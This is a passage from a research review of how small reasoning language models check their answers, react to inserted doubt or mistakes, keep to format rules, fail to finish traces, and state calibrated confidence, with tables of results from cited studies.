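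A more specific prompt worked much better. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to fix a wrong answer, and cut the trace off after that answer. They then told the model, with examples, to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases. They used this prompt only on answers they knew were wrong, so they didn't test whether it would also lead the model to replace right answers with wrong ones. The model might also have solved some of these problems on a fresh attempt without the prompt.

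### Why most checks confirm right answers

The simplest explanation is that most first answers are right. For Qwen3-8B, about 81% were, so even random checks would mostly be of right answers.

Models also check more often on easy problems. Qwen3-8B's traces contained an average of 6.9 candidate answers on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025. Text after the first answer made up 48% of the trace on MATH-500 but only 23% on AIME. The model still wrote more tokens after its first answer on AIME (3,705 vs. 2,345), presumably because long solutions take longer to check. Kang and colleagues conclude that checking is poorly matched to difficulty. Models probably check easy problems more often because short solutions are quick to recheck and rewards based only on the final answer do little to discourage extra checking.

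Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, define self-doubt as spending excessive tokens on verifying an answer that is already correct. They had another model judge whether each trace was needlessly long and repeatedly verified correct information, rather than counting those tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B met both criteria in 62% of its traces on MATH-500 but only 5.9% on the easier GSM8K. This seems to conflict with the finding that easy problems get more checks, but the two studies measured different things, and GSM8K traces are short.

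Peng and colleagues suggest that models doubt themselves because they defer too much to the user. They prompted models to check first whether the question was missing information and, if not, to answer in as few tokens as possible. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's average response shrank from 3,095 to 1,922 tokens, while its accuracy barely changed (92.8% vs. 92.2%). This only weakly supports their explanation, because the request for brevity alone could have shortened the responses that much. They tested no model smaller than 14B.

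### Stopping when the answer settles

If a model often has the right answer well before it stops, software could end the trace early. *Reasoning Without Self-Doubt* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, called Dynasor-CoT. At regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, the software adds the line "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" to a copy of the trace. The model completes the line with its current answer, while the original trace continues unaffected. The software discards any answer followed by a word such as "wait" or "hmm", and ends the reasoning once several answers in a row agree.

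A Hao AI Lab post reports that on 2023 AMC problems, a DeepSeek R1 model typically had the right answer after 830 tokens but went on to produce about 2,700. Stopping at that point would require already knowing the right answer, because the model can also settle on a wrong one. A practical substitute is to stop once several answers agree, which saved up to 29% of tokens at about the same accuracy in R1-Distill models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

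Stopping early saves tokens whether the answer is right or wrong. If the model has settled on a wrong answer, stopping also removes any remaining chance of correcting it, but the small loss of accuracy suggests that this chance was low.

### Checks before the first answer

A model can also check intermediate results, which might be more useful because fewer later steps depend on a mistake caught early. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to find such checks in traces from four models, including Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. About 85% to 95% of the checks led to no correction. These include both checks that confirmed a correct result and checks that missed a mistake.

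The researchers then tried suppressing the checks. A small classifier detected when a model was about to recheck its work, and the software inserted a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking". In a selective version, the software first looked up the 30 most similar checks from earlier traces and intervened only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

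| Model | Accuracy: normal | All checks suppressed | Selective | Tokens: normal | All checks suppressed | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 8,386 | 7,467 | 7,736 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 11,361 | 10,071 | 10,386 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 10,293 | 8,988 | 9,379 |

Suppressing every check lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the rare corrections do matter. The within-question comparison for Qwen3-4B also suggested this. Suppressing checks selectively avoided most or all of that loss, although differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

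### Inserting a sentence of doubt

*Self Doubt Interventions on Chain-of-Thought*, a blog post by martianlantern, describes an experiment that added doubt to the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen models on GSM8K. After a model had completed a trace, the software inserted "Wait! I seem to have made a mistake." at some point in it and let the model continue from there. The post's results are approximate.

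| Model | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 58–59% | about 70% |
| 7B | mid-70s | high 70s |
| 14B | low 80s | high 80s |

The traces became longer, especially when the sentence came near the end, but the post gives no token counts. It also doesn't report how many right answers became wrong, so the gains show only that more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

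These results come from a personal blog post and need confirmation. The accuracy without the inserted sentence is suspiciously low, since Peng and colleagues measured 92.4% for the same 14B model on GSM8K. The blogger made the models reason in numbered steps and answer in a fixed format, which may have lowered their accuracy, and the extra text may only have reversed some of that loss. A fair comparison would also insert a neutral sentence, such as "Let me continue", to separate the effect of doubt from that of having more room to reason.

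### Inserting a mistake

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted various disruptions into traces from nine models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used only problems that every model had already solved. For each problem, they cut the model's own trace at one of five points, changed or added a step, and had the model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters and the opening of a train of thought about an unrelated topic.

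The table shows accuracy on logic problems after one inserted wrong step and after five, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between insertions. The last column, from a separate analysis, shows how much longer the trace became after one wrong step, excluding the inserted text.

| Model | Right after one wrong step | Right after five | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% | +32% |
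| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% | +9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% | +20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% | +10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% | +14% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% | +16% |

Models with 7 billion parameters or more nearly always recovered from one wrong step, but the 1.5B model often did not. The wrong step may not have caused all of its failures, because a model can fail on a problem it has solved before. Its further decline from 63% to 46% is clearer evidence that added mistakes hurt its performance.

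Expressions of doubt became more common right after a disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. This suggests that doubt responds to problems in the text and is not just a habit from training. It was also slightly more common in traces that went on to reach the right answer. But even a correct step written by another model could prompt a "wait", and many of the doubts were about obvious interruptions. When the researchers grouped the doubtful sentences by meaning, the largest groups included "Wait, no." and "Let me switch gears and focus on that." Recognizing that a passage about the American Civil War doesn't belong in an algebra problem is much easier than finding one's own mistake in the algebra.

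The researchers then added the word "Wait" after each disruption. On logic problems, this raised the share of problems that a model solved in at least five of eight attempts. The gain was 2 to 7 points for the 1.5B model and 1 to 4 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, depending on where the disruption occurred. Averaged over all nine models, the gain was 7 to 21 points when the trace had drifted to an unrelated topic, but less than 1 point when it contained a wrong step. "Wait" seems to help models return to the question much more than it helps them find mistakes.

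Von Recum and colleagues give doubt a larger role in recovery, partly because accuracy fell more consistently after another model paraphrased the trace than after any other change. The paraphrases expressed doubt about half as often as usual, and the models continued in that more confident style. In several R1-Distill models, the traces became about 60% shorter. But the loss of accuracy can't be attributed to the reduced doubt alone, because paraphrasing alters much more than doubt, and about 7% of the paraphrased mathematics traces were not equivalent to the originals.

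### Recovering from an entire wrong solution

Recovery is much harder when the trace contains a complete wrong solution. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested R1-Distill models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding. They had each model continue a reasoning trace that began with one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the actual question. The wrong solutions came from R1-Distill-1.5B.

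Accuracy fell for every kind of text, by up to 92% of its original value. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised it by 15 to 34 points after wrong solutions and complete solutions to altered questions. Even then, the models reached at most about half their accuracy when starting from scratch. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

"But wait" after a wrong solution produced a larger gain than "Wait" after a wrong step, where the gain was tiny. Most models in the earlier experiment already recovered from a single wrong step, which left little room for improvement. A complete wrong solution leaves much more to repair, and it also presents the model with a finished answer.

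Larger models weren't always better at recovering. When the inserted text was a short opening about an unrelated question, the smallest R1-Distill model was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70B model's failures. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once, but it only checked details within the irrelevant reasoning and never identified that it was answering the wrong question.

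Many small models also have trouble locating mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues gave models traces containing errors and asked them to identify the first wrong step. On arithmetic, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B found it 55% of the time and the 7B version 88%. On sorting words alphabetically, the rates were only 12% and 16%. A model that can't locate a mistake may still reach the right answer by starting again with a different method, but writing "wait" and going over the same steps again is unlikely to help.

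## Does reasoning aloud help a small model keep to the required format?

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help small models keep to a required format. It tends to help with rules that take planning, such as using a certain letter six times, and to hurt with rules that one stray character can break, such as avoiding commas. A model that reasons first can also run out of tokens before it answers.

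### Scoring format separately

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each of which requires a single letter.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Right and well formed | 60 |
| Wrong but well formed | 15 |
| Right but badly formed | 10 |
| Never finished | 15 |

Out of 100 responses, a strict grader that accepts only correct answers in the required format gives an accuracy of 60%. A lenient grader that also accepts correct answers in badly formatted output gives 70%. A grader that drops every response it can't parse gives 80%, because 60 of the remaining 75 are correct.

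The strict grader counts 40 errors, but only 15 of them are wrong answers in the right form. If doubt markers were more common in those 40 runs, the cause could be bad reasoning, bad formatting or unfinished traces. Research on doubt risks confusing these causes. Some of the apparent errors that Pandey and colleagues re-examined were format mismatches, and the few wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 "repaired" by rechecking changed only in format.

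### What happens when models reason first

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 models on two instruction-following benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine rules, and a model that breaks one rule can automatically fail others that depend on it. The models answered each prompt directly, then again after being told to think step by step about the rules. When they reasoned first, 13 of 14 models followed a smaller share of the rules on IFEval, as did every model on ComplexBench.

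The table shows the small models' results on IFEval, in percent, along with two of the four remedies that the researchers tried.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Reasoning + self-reflection | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 34.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16.8 | 13.7 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4 | 61.9 | 64.9 | 68.8 |
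| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.9 | 25.1 | 36.4 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.7 |

Only the two R1-Distill models are reasoning models. They write a trace by default, so the prompt may just have added to their reasoning. The prompt also imposed a format rule of its own by telling models to label their reasoning "THINK:" and their answer "ANSWER:". A small model that missed the labels could have lost points for it.

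In self-reflection, the model checks its answer against each rule and revises it if necessary. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by almost 17 points, to well above its score without reasoning, but lowered the scores of two of the smallest models. Rechecking rarely repairs a wrong answer in mathematics, but a forbidden comma is probably much easier to find than a flaw in a derivation.

The classifier is a separate model, trained for each target model, that predicts whether reasoning will help with a given instruction. It improved on always reasoning for all seven small models, but five of them still did slightly better by always answering directly. (The comparison is approximate, because the classifier's scores cover only half of the prompts.)

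The other two remedies did little to help small models on IFEval. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the scores of the three small Llama models by 22 to 28 points. Letting the model decide whether to reason didn't change the scores of the larger two, and models generally chose to reason too often.

### Rules that reasoning helps with and rules that it hurts

A cleaner test uses models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, which keeps the weights and prompt the same. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran this test on IFEval with Qwen3 and Tencent's Hunyuan models, scoring only the final answer. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which the model followed every rule by 3.5 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.4 for Qwen3-4B and 1.3 for Qwen3-8B. It raised the share by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-1.8B and 3.3 for Hunyuan-4B, and made no difference for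 Hunyuan-7B.

These net changes are much smaller than most of the drops that Li and colleagues found, but between 12% and 24% of prompts, depending on the small model, switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Reasoning helped with word counts, letter counts and the number of placeholders in a text. It hurt when the rule was to avoid commas, write only in lowercase or end with an exact phrase. It made no consistent difference for valid JSON or for choosing from a fixed list of answers.

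Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so those results can't confirm the pattern. The Hunyuan results are a fairer test, and they show the same pattern. In the three small Hunyuan models, reasoning improved compliance with the planning rules by 11 to 20 points and reduced compliance with the exact-form rules by 5 to 10.

Longer final answers explain much of the harm, since a longer answer is more likely to contain a stray comma. Across Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning lowered compliance with exact-form rules by 8.5 points, but by only about 2 points among pairs of answers with similar lengths. Li and colleagues read individual cases and also found that reasoning led models to add explanations or comments that broke a rule. However, they found that reasoning helped with JSON and with putting the whole answer in quotation marks, so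 the two studies don't agree on every rule.

Reasoning may help more when the instruction is unusual or hard to understand. *IndicIFEval* (2026), which tests instruction following in 14 Indian languages, reports that reasoning mode improved Qwen3's scores by about 5 to 8 points, but the 0.6B model gained almost nothing. Qwen3 also did better with reasoning on *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark whose instructions go against habits models learn in training.

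### Losing track of the instruction

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws a model's attention away from the rules. When a language model generates a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers measured the average weight on the tokens that state the rules:

α(t) = (1/|C|) · Σ a(t, j), summed over all tokens j in C

Here C is the set of those tokens and a(t, j) is the weight on token j when the model generates token t. They averaged this over the model's layers and the tokens of the answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the weight was usually lower after reasoning. On average, it fell further when reasoning made compliance worse.

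Some of this drop occurs because the attention weights at each step add up to 1, so any text between the instruction and the answer tends to leave less for the instruction. The larger drop in the failures is better evidence that lost attention matters, but doesn't show that it caused them. If distance from the instruction were the main problem, longer reasoning should also do more harm. Among the small models, however, the length of the reasoning correlated only weakly with its effect on IFEval scores (−0.18 to 0.15).

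The link with length looks stronger in mathematics. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a benchmark they built from 420 problems, each with one to three checkable rules for the response. The best small model, Qwen3-4B, followed every rule on 44% of problems, compared with 38% for Qwen3-8B and 17% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-0.6B, compliance fell as reasoning traces grew longer. Difficulty could explain part of this, because the models also followed rules more often on the easiest problems, which usually need the shortest traces.

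### Formatting can make the answer worse

Format rules can also interfere with the reasoning. On MathIF, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy fell from 52.9% without the rules to 31.7% with them, while Qwen3-8B's fell only from 69.5% to 66.4%.

Few responses were both correct and compliant, and Fu, Gu and colleagues argue from this that models often sacrifice one to achieve the other. But few responses would be both even if the two were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32.1% of the problems and followed every rule on 27.9%, so by chance alone about 9% of its responses would be correct and compliant, 23% correct but not compliant, and 19% compliant but wrong. The fall in correctness when the researchers added the rules is better evidence of a conflict.

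Asking for JSON similarly lowers accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with reasoning mode off. Average accuracy on mathematics, science and logic fell by 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.5 for OLMo3-7B and 3.4 for SmolLM3-3B. These drops mostly reflect worse answers, because the researchers tried to find the answer even when the formatting was broken.

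The losses grew to 8.7, 6.7 and 4.8 points with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required structure. So the format request itself caused at least half of the loss in each model. Models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned first, either in a separate trace or in a plain answer that they reformatted afterwards. In a test of writing quality, however, reformatting doubled SmolLM3-3B's loss when reasoning mode was on.

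*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three even smaller models, of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, none of them trained to reason. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid JSON from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The 19.7% includes right answers in JSON that software couldn't use. Without those, accuracy barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. Whether constrained decoding appears to hurt accuracy therefore depends on the scoring rule, as in the example of the 100 runs.

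Constrained decoding clearly reduced accuracy in a calendar task. When the prompt simply asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for JSON, all 200 outputs were valid and 91.5% had the right details. When the software enforced the structure, all were still valid but only 48% had the right details. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only mistake was the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. This looks more like a problem with how the decoder handled that field than a general loss of reasoning.

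In a smaller test, Ray let four models reason freely and put the answer into JSON afterwards. All outputs were valid and 40.7% were right, compared with 26.8% when software enforced JSON from the start. So the main benefit of reasoning aloud may be better answers, while software enforces the format.

### Judging compliance by the trace

A disorderly trace may not lead to a badly formed answer, because models often ignore format rules completely in their traces. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 questions with rules such as "use JSON", "use only capital letters" or "reason in French". One prompt applied the rule to the reasoning trace, and another to the reasoning in the final response. On average, the traces followed the rule 15.6% of the time and the final responses 57.3%. No model wrote its trace in JSON or in capitals, though gpt-oss-120B used JSON correctly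 in 75% of its final responses.

The two figures come from separate runs, so they don't show how often an answer followed a rule that its trace broke. The smallest model also had 14 billion parameters. But if models write ordinary prose in their traces even when told not to, that prose is no reason to expect a badly formatted answer.

Whether a trace discusses the rule also barely predicts whether the answer follows it. A model can write "I must not use commas" and then use one. Senthil Kumar used a search model to score how relevant the closest passage in each Qwen3 trace was to the rule. The correlation between this score and compliance was about 0.02 for planning rules, −0.05 for exact-form rules, and about 0.15 for the rest. Relevance was highest in the 39 cases where reasoning made a model break a planning rule that it had followed without reasoning. A program can check the final answer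 directly for commas or valid JSON, so there is little reason to infer compliance from the trace.

### Traces that never reach an answer

A model can also fail to give any answer because it never stops reasoning. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B twice on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with a limit of 10,000 tokens.

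| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that finished | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy when finished | 96.5% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy when unfinished | 11.5% | 6.6% |

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the accuracy gap between finished and unfinished traces. In the first run, among the five easiest problem numbers of each AIME paper, accuracy was 95.5% for finished traces and 18.2% for unfinished ones. Among the five hardest, all 18 finished traces were right and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong. On AIME 2025, the model was right on all 11 problems it finished and none of the 19 it didn't.

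The grader could mark an unfinished trace as right because it searched the whole output for an answer and, as a last resort, took the last number. The researchers attribute these cases to memorized answers, but the model might also have solved the problem and been checking its work when it ran out of tokens.

The share of unfinished traces is probably higher than it would be in normal use. The researchers always had the model choose the most probable next token, a setting that DeepSeek advises against because it can cause endless repetition. The two runs should have been almost identical with this setting, so the difference between them suggests that small technical details can determine whether a trace finishes. Some traces might also have finished with a higher limit.

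The early text of a reasoning trace is a weak predictor of whether the trace will finish. A classifier that used repetition and next-token entropy in the first 50 to 300 tokens reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60 in predicting which traces would finish.

A reasoning trace can use up the available length before the model produces the required structure. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an evaluation that turned reasoning off for a test with structured output to avoid this.

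### Reasoning that continues into the answer

Software can instead force the trace to end, but the model may keep reasoning in its answer. Oladri and colleagues ended traces after 256 tokens and found almost no loss of accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. They conclude that 256 tokens of reasoning are enough for such problems. However, the cap applied only to text inside the think tags, so the model could continue its working in the answer.

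Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied what they call spurious CoT termination, in which a model continues reasoning after the closing tag. They used two methods, including Dynasor-CoT, that insert the tag to stop reasoning early. In some cases, the model kept reasoning after the inserted tag, often writing "Wait" several times, and later produced its own closing tag. This never happened when the model ended its reasoning on its own.

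The measured rate of continued reasoning was only 2% to 3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the one small model in the study, compared with 16% to 28% for the 14B version. But the measure counts only cases with a second closing tag, so it may miss some. When the software stopped the 1.5B model's reasoning early, its average answer grew from 769 tokens to about 1,100. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the inserted tag, its answers shrank to between 386 and 557 tokens and its accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points.

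Extra text matters most when the required format is strict. A grader that looks for the last boxed number can ignore it, but a program that requires a single letter after the closing tag will fail.

Turning off reasoning mode also doesn't reliably limit a model to the answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that with the mode off, Qwen3-4B still wrote reasoning or other extra text in about half of its multiple-choice answers. A strict instruction to give only the answer reduced that share to 7%, but had almost no effect on answers to open-ended questions.

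### Does doubt predict a badly formed answer?

No known study tests whether doubt markers in a trace predict answers in the wrong format. They probably predict missing answers, since both are more common in long traces. But a model that finishes a hesitant trace may be no more likely to use the wrong format, such as writing "7 packs" instead of "B".

The closest evidence comes from two experiments by Fu, Gu and colleagues. In the first, whenever R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its trace, software added "Wait" to make it continue. As the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight, the model followed fewer of the rules on grade-school problems. The problems were the same throughout, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the word from that of the extra text.

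In the second experiment, the researchers added "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the rules. The share of problems on which the 1.5B model followed every rule rose from 17.1% to 21.7%, although the share it solved fell from 31.7% to 22.4%. Compliance improved even with the added "Wait", so the word itself is unlikely to make models break format rules. The result fits better with the idea that they lose track of instructions given long before the answer.

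A direct test would compare finished traces for the same question, all written under the same format rule. Researchers would count the doubt markers before well-formed and badly formed answers, separately for right and wrong answers.

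## Are the confidence levels that small models state informative?

The confidence small models state is only a weak guide to which of their answers are wrong, because they state high confidence in almost every answer. Reasoning before answering can make stated confidence more informative, but most of the evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters. Special training can do the same for small models, mainly in mathematics.

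### Asking for a confidence level

Researchers usually ask for a number, a phrase or several guesses, as Devic and colleagues did. When asked for several guesses, the model gives each one a probability. For the question about packs of pens, it might reply "7 packs, 80%; 6 packs, 15%; 8 packs, 5%", and its confidence is the 80% it gave the top guess.

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

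Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% as its confidence has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead gave 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its calibration error would be about 0.29 and its AUROC would be 1.

The way a model is asked for its confidence can affect calibration error and AUROC differently. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B trivia questions and had it rate its confidence on a scale of ten phrases with probability ranges. The calibration error was 0.042 and the AUROC was 0.782. When they asked for a bare probability instead, the calibration error rose to 0.184, but the AUROC improved slightly to 0.806.

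### Ordinary small models

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of them trained to reason. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (grade-school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

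The median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both benchmarks. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose toward this level while their confidence hardly changed. For the nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.58. The table shows the ARC-Challenge results for five of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error after correction | AUROC |
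|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.538 |

The correction, called Platt scaling, uses 200 questions with known answers to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. It makes Gemma3-1B look very well calibrated because the corrected confidence is about 25% for nearly every answer, and the model is right about as often as someone guessing among four options. The curve always rises, so it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence and the AUROC stays the same.

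Shen also tested whether each model could answer the questions it was more confident about and pass the rest to a person, with a statistical guarantee that at most 20% of its answers would be wrong. Of the models with up to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-7B met this requirement, and only on ARC-Challenge. It answered 93.3% of the questions and got 10.8% of those wrong, compared with 12.1% when it answered all of them. It met the requirement because it was accurate overall, and its stated confidence contributed very little.

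### Small reasoning models

The confidence stated by small reasoning models is also high most of the time. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Gemma4-E2B on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence.

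Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was still somewhat informative. Its AUROC averaged 0.72 on eight mathematics benchmarks and 0.66 on eight others, most of them factual. The model's accuracy was 59% on the mathematics benchmarks and 45% on the others, with calibration errors of 0.34 and 0.47. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94% on the first group and 92% on the second, so it barely fell on the harder group.

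These AUROCs are higher than those of Shen's ordinary models and similar to the 0.63 to 0.67 that Pandey and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B. But the benchmarks differ, so the comparison can't show that reasoning training raised the AUROCs.

### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

Yoon and colleagues more directly compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The questions came from two trivia datasets and from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Yoon and colleagues reported that the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in their tables are identical on all six datasets. One set is probably a copying error, so the evidence may cover only five models.

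This problem doesn't affect a separate test in which the models stated their confidence only as a phrase. In that test, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.673 to 0.778 and cut its calibration error from 0.169 to 0.079.

The researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces to find out which part of the reasoning matters, then asked the model for its answer and confidence again. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed expressions such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it removed what the researchers call slow thinking, such as exploring alternatives and backtracking, and kept only the steps that supported the final answer. A third version left out the passage where the model assessed its own confidence.

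| Trace | TriviaQA: calibration error | AUROC | NonambigQA: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No words of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No slow thinking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing slow thinking worsened calibration the most. Without the rejected alternatives, the reasoning contained only support for the model's answer, and the model became overconfident.

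Removing the words of doubt also made the model more confident, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers better than before. On TriviaQA, its stated confidence was almost always 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were usually right. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the use of just two levels. That can't be the whole explanation, because merging levels that are already in the right order never raises the AUROC. The words of doubt may have lowered the model's confidence with little regard to whether its answers were right. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 could perhaps answer many of the questions itself and may have made correct statements sound firmer as it edited.

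There are reasons to expect the confidence levels that small models state to be less informative. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models shrinks as the models get smaller. Devic and colleagues found that reasoning training lowered the AUROC of a 7B model's stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor differences between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on short factual questions, including TriviaQA. It suggests that such questions need too little reasoning for a difference to appear, but Yoon and colleagues found a difference on TriviaQA.

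### Does a model know more than its reader?

A model that could sense its own uncertainty directly would have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about its reliability that someone reading the same text lacks. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) argue that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B does not have this. They gave the model 270 factual and mathematical questions and controlled how long it reasoned, adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped early.

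In Podolak and Verma's experiments, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 with no reasoning. This rose to 0.80 within 500 tokens of reasoning and eventually to 0.88. On factual questions, confidence became more informative even though accuracy hardly changed. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model can't directly report a hidden sense of uncertainty. It has to generate alternatives first, and its stated confidence then summarizes what it has written.

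In one test, GPT-4o-mini read the reasoning traces, listed the candidate answers in each one, and predicted which answer the model that wrote the trace would choose. The more evenly GPT-4o-mini's prediction was spread over the candidates, the higher the trace's uncertainty score. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the original model's own confidence.

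So someone who has the full trace may gain little by also asking the model how sure it is. But the result doesn't rule out that the model has special access to information about its own uncertainty. The prompt told it to keep reevaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and one published trace includes "I'm pretty confident about that." The model could therefore have written that information into the trace, where GPT-4o-mini would read it. The two scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful, even though they were about equally accurate overall.

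The low AUROC without reasoning shows that the model doesn't state useful confidence immediately, but it may still have internal information about whether it is right.

### Thinking longer and rereading the trace

More reasoning doesn't always make a model's stated confidence more reliable. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four large commercial reasoning models on five question-answering benchmarks. All four were generally overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

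The researchers varied the amount of reasoning for two of the models. On GPQA, more reasoning raised accuracy and reduced the calibration error. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error grew. They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. With more reasoning, that average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

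In another test, called introspective uncertainty quantification, a fresh session of the same model received the original trace and assessed the answer. One prompt was neutral, another asked for flaws in the reasoning, and a third did the same but hid the original confidence.

| Model | Initial calibration | More reasoning, on questions it always got wrong | Rereading the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
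| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Best of the four | Confidence up 2 points | Worse |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Second best | Not tested | Better |
| o3-mini | Poor | Confidence up 7 points | Better |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Poor | Not tested | Not tested |

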